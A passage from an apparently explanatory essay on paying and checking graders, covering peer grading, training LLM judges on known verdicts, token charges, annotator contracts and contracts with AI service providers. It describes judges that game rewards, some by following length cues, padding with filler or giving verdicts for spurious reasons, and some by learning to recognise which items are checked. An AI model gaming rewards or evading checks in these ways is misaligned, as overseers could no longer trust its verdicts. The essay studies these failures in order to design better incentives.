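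The scheme still takes a lot of work. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports on four later classes of 118 to 194 students, each with 11 assignments. Assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per class, more than a fifth of the essays at the lowest estimate. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown also point out that checking high marks and allowing appeals against low ones doesn't deter a student who gives every essay an average mark. Random checks do, because that mark will be wrong for the best and worst essays. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) looks for ways to reduce the number of checks, but basing checks on graders' reports gives graders a reason to submit whatever report avoids a check.

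### Setting the payment

A payer rarely knows how accurate graders are or how much effort reading takes. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, propose learning the best payment over many rounds without trusted verdicts. If two graders make independent errors and agree on a fraction $m$ of yes-or-no items, each grader's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2m - 1}}{2}$$

When graders agree on 68% of items, the formula estimates their accuracy at 80%, which matches the careful graders above. But graders who all follow the same cue agree on everything, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%. Trusted checks avoid this mistake. A payer could raise $p \times W$ in steps and stop when accuracy on the checked items no longer improves.

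### Training a judge on known verdicts

Developers who train an AI grader usually know the right verdict for every training item, so they can check each of the grader's verdicts before giving the reward, and $p$ is 1. Reasoning doesn't reduce the grader's reward unless the developer deducts something for each token. In theory, any reward for correct verdicts should then be enough to make careful grading worthwhile.

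Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in this way, giving a reward of 1 for naming the better answer and 0 otherwise. They built 22,000 pairs without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result. For 17,000 chat requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse reply to the original. Accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, rose from 54.0% to 73.4% for the smaller model and from 69.5% to 82.7% for the larger one. However, a judge may learn from the chat pairs to notice which answer is slightly off topic, which is only one part of judging quality.

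A stricter version rewarded the judge only if its verdict was right with the two answers shown in either order. A judge that always picks the first answer earns half of the ordinary rewards but none of the strict ones. On one test set, the strict rule reduced the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. The judges' reasoning settled at around 500 tokens, although the reward had no term for length.

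Penalizing wrong verdicts did not improve the results overall. The training method, GRPO, normally rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so widening the gap between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts has little effect by itself. The size of the penalty $W$ matters mainly when the reward includes another term, such as a deduction for token use.

### When the reward for correct verdicts discourages reasoning

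A reward for correct verdicts doesn't always preserve careful reasoning, even without a penalty for using more tokens. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained judges on human yes-or-no labels from Netflix. One task was to decide whether a user's query was sensitive. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B under several rewards. F1 measures accuracy, giving both verdicts equal weight, and has a maximum of 1.

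| Reward | F1 | Tokens per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | about 300 |
| Correct verdict only | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Plus a bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 (the limit) |
| Minus a penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | about 990 |
| Plus a length bonus only for correct verdicts, up to the target | 0.851 | about 980 |

Rewarding only the verdict cut Qwen's reasoning almost in half and lowered its F1 to 0.748, the level the untrained model reached without reasoning. An ideal judge would have kept reasoning, since it helped and the reward didn't penalize it. Dong and colleagues explain that quick guesses improved faster early in training, so training moved the model toward guessing. But the same reward improved Qwen on one of the study's three other tasks and improved a Mistral model on all four.

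The other rows show that rewarding long reasoning can turn length into a new cue. The judge wrote repetitive nonsense up to the limit when it got a bonus for every token, and coherent filler followed by a guess when it was given a target length. The last two judges in the table wrote about the same amount, but their F1 scores differed by 0.09.

Limiting the bonus to correct verdicts helps because reading still earns more than following the cue. If the bonus adds $b$ to each correct verdict, a judge that writes filler and follows the cue earns $0.636(1+b)$ in the earlier example, while one that reads earns $0.74(1+b)$. But a judge that follows the cue earns more with filler than without it, so the bonus alone can't ensure that the extra text contributes to the verdict.

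### Rewarding the reasons as well

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which *R-Align* (2026) calls "spurious correctness". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, saw this while training DeepSeek's judges. They first collected sample judgments for the model to imitate, and for some of these they told the model which answer was best. The resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts instead of evaluating the answers carefully, especially on reasoning tasks. In a later training stage, the reward was +1 if the judge gave its highest score to the known best answer and −1 otherwise.

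One remedy is to reward a judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a score for the reasoning by the score for the verdict, so a judge can't make up for a wrong verdict with a good explanation. This worked better than rewarding the verdict alone. Rewarding only the reasoning failed because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) went further and scored each rationale on whether it is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict.

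However, someone or something has to grade the reasoning. If the grader is another LLM judge that gives higher scores to long or confidently phrased reasoning, the trained judge can learn to write that way. The developer would then need trusted checks on the second grader as well.

### Charging for tokens

In one common form of token charge, which *Think Dense, Not Long* describes, a correct answer earns 1 minus the charge and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose careful reading takes 500 tokens and following the cue takes none. With the earlier match rates, reading earns more only while

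$$0.74\,(1 - 500\gamma) \ge 0.636$$

where $\gamma$ is the charge per token. The limit is about 0.028 per 100 tokens. If the developer balances the training pairs so that the cue is right half the time, the limit rises to 0.065. A developer who wants to charge for tokens should therefore balance the data first.

Poorly designed incentives for short reasoning can eliminate reasoning altogether. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports three attempts to control reasoning length in a model trained on a judge's verdicts. Rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced its length to zero. A two-sided rule cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, which didn't push the model toward an artificial length.

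The penalty for longer reasoning can also vary with the question. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that penalizes length more on easy prompts than on hard ones, judging difficulty by how often the model succeeds. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) replaces the penalty with a bonus on questions where longer reasoning has improved accuracy. Wrong answers also receive the bonus, so it could encourage the padding that Dong and colleagues found. These methods are for reasoning models in general, and a developer would have to test whether they keep a judge from relying on cues.

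### Contracts for human annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company should monitor and pay the people who label training data when it can't directly observe how careful they are. Comparing annotators with an expert works badly for matters of taste. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a comparison, a careful annotator matches a careful expert only 52% of the time, while a coin flip would match 50% of the time. The paper therefore proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves.

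It then compares two kinds of contract with an ideal in which the company could see each annotator's quality. A bonus contract pays one of two amounts, depending on whether the annotator's monitored score is high enough. A linear contract pays in proportion to the score. With $n$ monitored items, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with a bonus contract and $1/n$ with a linear contract. Monitoring 1,000 items instead of 100 would thus cut the shortfall by a factor of about 4 with a bonus contract and 10 with a linear contract. No other kind of contract improves on the linear rate.

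These results assume that a careless annotator chooses at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and would pass the self-consistency check more easily than a careful reader with occasional doubts. Linear pay would then reward the shortcut more precisely. A company could reduce the problem by also checking annotators on pairs where the longer answer is worse.

### When the judge is a service

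A developer who buys grading from another company can't choose the judge's training reward. The provider pays for the computing and can use a cheaper model or a smaller token budget without telling the developer. Two papers from 2026 study such contracts for AI services in general, and their reasoning also applies to judges.

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) let the user check a cheap signal, such as answer length, before deciding whether to pay for a closer evaluation. They give efficient ways to find the best contract when there are few models or few possible evaluation results. They also give an efficient way to find the best contract for getting the provider to use the most expensive model when the cheap signal and the closer evaluation are independent. Outside such cases, even an approximately best contract can be too hard to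 compute. The analysis assumes the user knows what each model costs to run and how likely it is to produce each evaluation result.

In one of their examples, the better model costs the provider 1 to run and produces an answer worth 2 to the user. The cheaper model costs nothing to run and produces a worthless answer. Evaluating the answer costs the user 1. A user who always evaluates and pays 1 for a good answer spends 2 to receive 2, and so gains nothing even though the answer is worth more than it costs to produce.

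Random checks reduce the cost of checking, but no best contract exists because the user can always do better by checking less often and paying more for each checked answer that passes. If the user checks half of the answers and pays 2 for each pass, the provider still earns 1 on average, but checking costs only 0.5, so the user keeps 0.5. If the user checks one answer in 100 and pays 100 for a pass, the user keeps 0.99. This is the same trade-off as between $p$ and $W$.

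Saig and colleagues consider that unrealistic and show that either of two restrictions restores a best contract. The first is that the user can't commit to a rate of checking. The second is that a checked answer can't earn more than an unchecked one, because a closer look usually finds faults. In this example, the second restriction removes the whole gain. If the user checks half the time, the provider needs at least 2 for passing a check to prefer the better model. The user then has to pay 2 for unchecked answers too. With the cost of checking, that comes to 2.5 for an answer worth 2.

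Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider who secretly chooses both a model and a token budget, and who receives a share $\alpha$ of the value of the result. More tokens improve quality, but by less and less. For each model there is a minimum share $\tau$ below which the provider won't spend any tokens. Above it, the accuracy the provider chooses to deliver is

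$$M\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $M$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach. As an invented example, let a cheap model have $M$ = 60% and $\tau$ = 0.04, and a better one $M$ = 80% and $\tau$ = 0.09.

| Situation | Provider's share | Accuracy | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| User can require the better model | 30% | 56% | 39.2 |
| Hidden choice, user pays enough for the better model | 60% | 68% | 27.2 |
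| Hidden choice, user accepts the cheap model | 20% | 48% | 38.4 |

If the user can't see which model the provider runs, the provider switches to the better model only at a share of about 60%, so the user is better off accepting the cheaper one. Both would benefit if the user could verify which model ran. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their contract model to six pairs of open-weight models on two test sets. In simulations, users and providers that learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted contracts.

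The analysis assumes that the user can measure quality. This is reasonable for a mathematics service with an answer key, but a user who could easily measure the quality of a judge's verdicts would have less need for the judge. In practice, the user has to estimate that quality from trusted checks.

### Where trusted checks are weakest

Trusted verdicts are scarcest where grading is hardest. With independent errors, the requirement is

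$$p \times W \ge \frac{\text{effort}}{(a - q)(2t - 1)}$$

where $a$, $q$ and $t$ are the accuracies of careful reading, the cue and the trusted source. Suppose reading a difficult item takes effort worth 0.5 and is right 70% of the time, the cue is right 60% of the time and the trusted source 75%. Then $p \times W$ has to reach 10, more than ten times the earlier figure, and each trusted verdict probably costs more as well.

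In some fields, developers can get trusted verdicts cheaply. *JURIST* (2026) trains judges of computer code on verdicts generated automatically by running tests. Newer judges may also need fewer training examples than the first judges did. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), a judge trained on about 30,000 examples averaged 79.4% across several benchmarks, while an older DeepSeek judge trained on more than 1.4 million averaged 65.2%. Differences in the underlying models may explain part of that gap. But verdicts on code and mathematics, however many there are, can't confirm that a judge grades essays or legal advice carefully.

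A trusted source that shares the grader's shortcut is worse than one that is merely inaccurate. If the source is still right 90% of the time but all of its errors follow the cue, the cue matches the source on 77% of items, while careful reading matches it on only 74%. Following the cue then earns a larger reward at any $p$ and $W$, and raising the reward only strengthens the incentive. Human labels that favour longer answers could easily have this effect, so developers need to test whether the trusted source relies on surface cues before using it to train a grader.

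Graders may also learn to recognise the checks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are checks and the reward for a match is 10. If 200 items look like checks and 60 of them are, reading those 200 carefully is worthwhile because the chance of a check times the reward, $p \times W$, is 3. Only 40 of the other 800 are checks, so $p \times W$ is 0.5 and the grader does better by following the cue. The reward would have to rise to about 19 to make the grader read those items carefully too.

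Wright and colleagues planned to hide essays with known marks among the real ones, without telling reviewers which were which. This works only if the known items look like the rest. Wrong answers that a language model wrote for a training set may not look like the answers a judge grades in use. It is safer to let the grader judge real items first, then pick some at random and get trusted verdicts on them. The grader can't tell from an item whether it will be checked, because nobody has chosen yet. If the judge has finished training, these checks create an incentive only for the people responsible for it, unless they use the results to retrain it.
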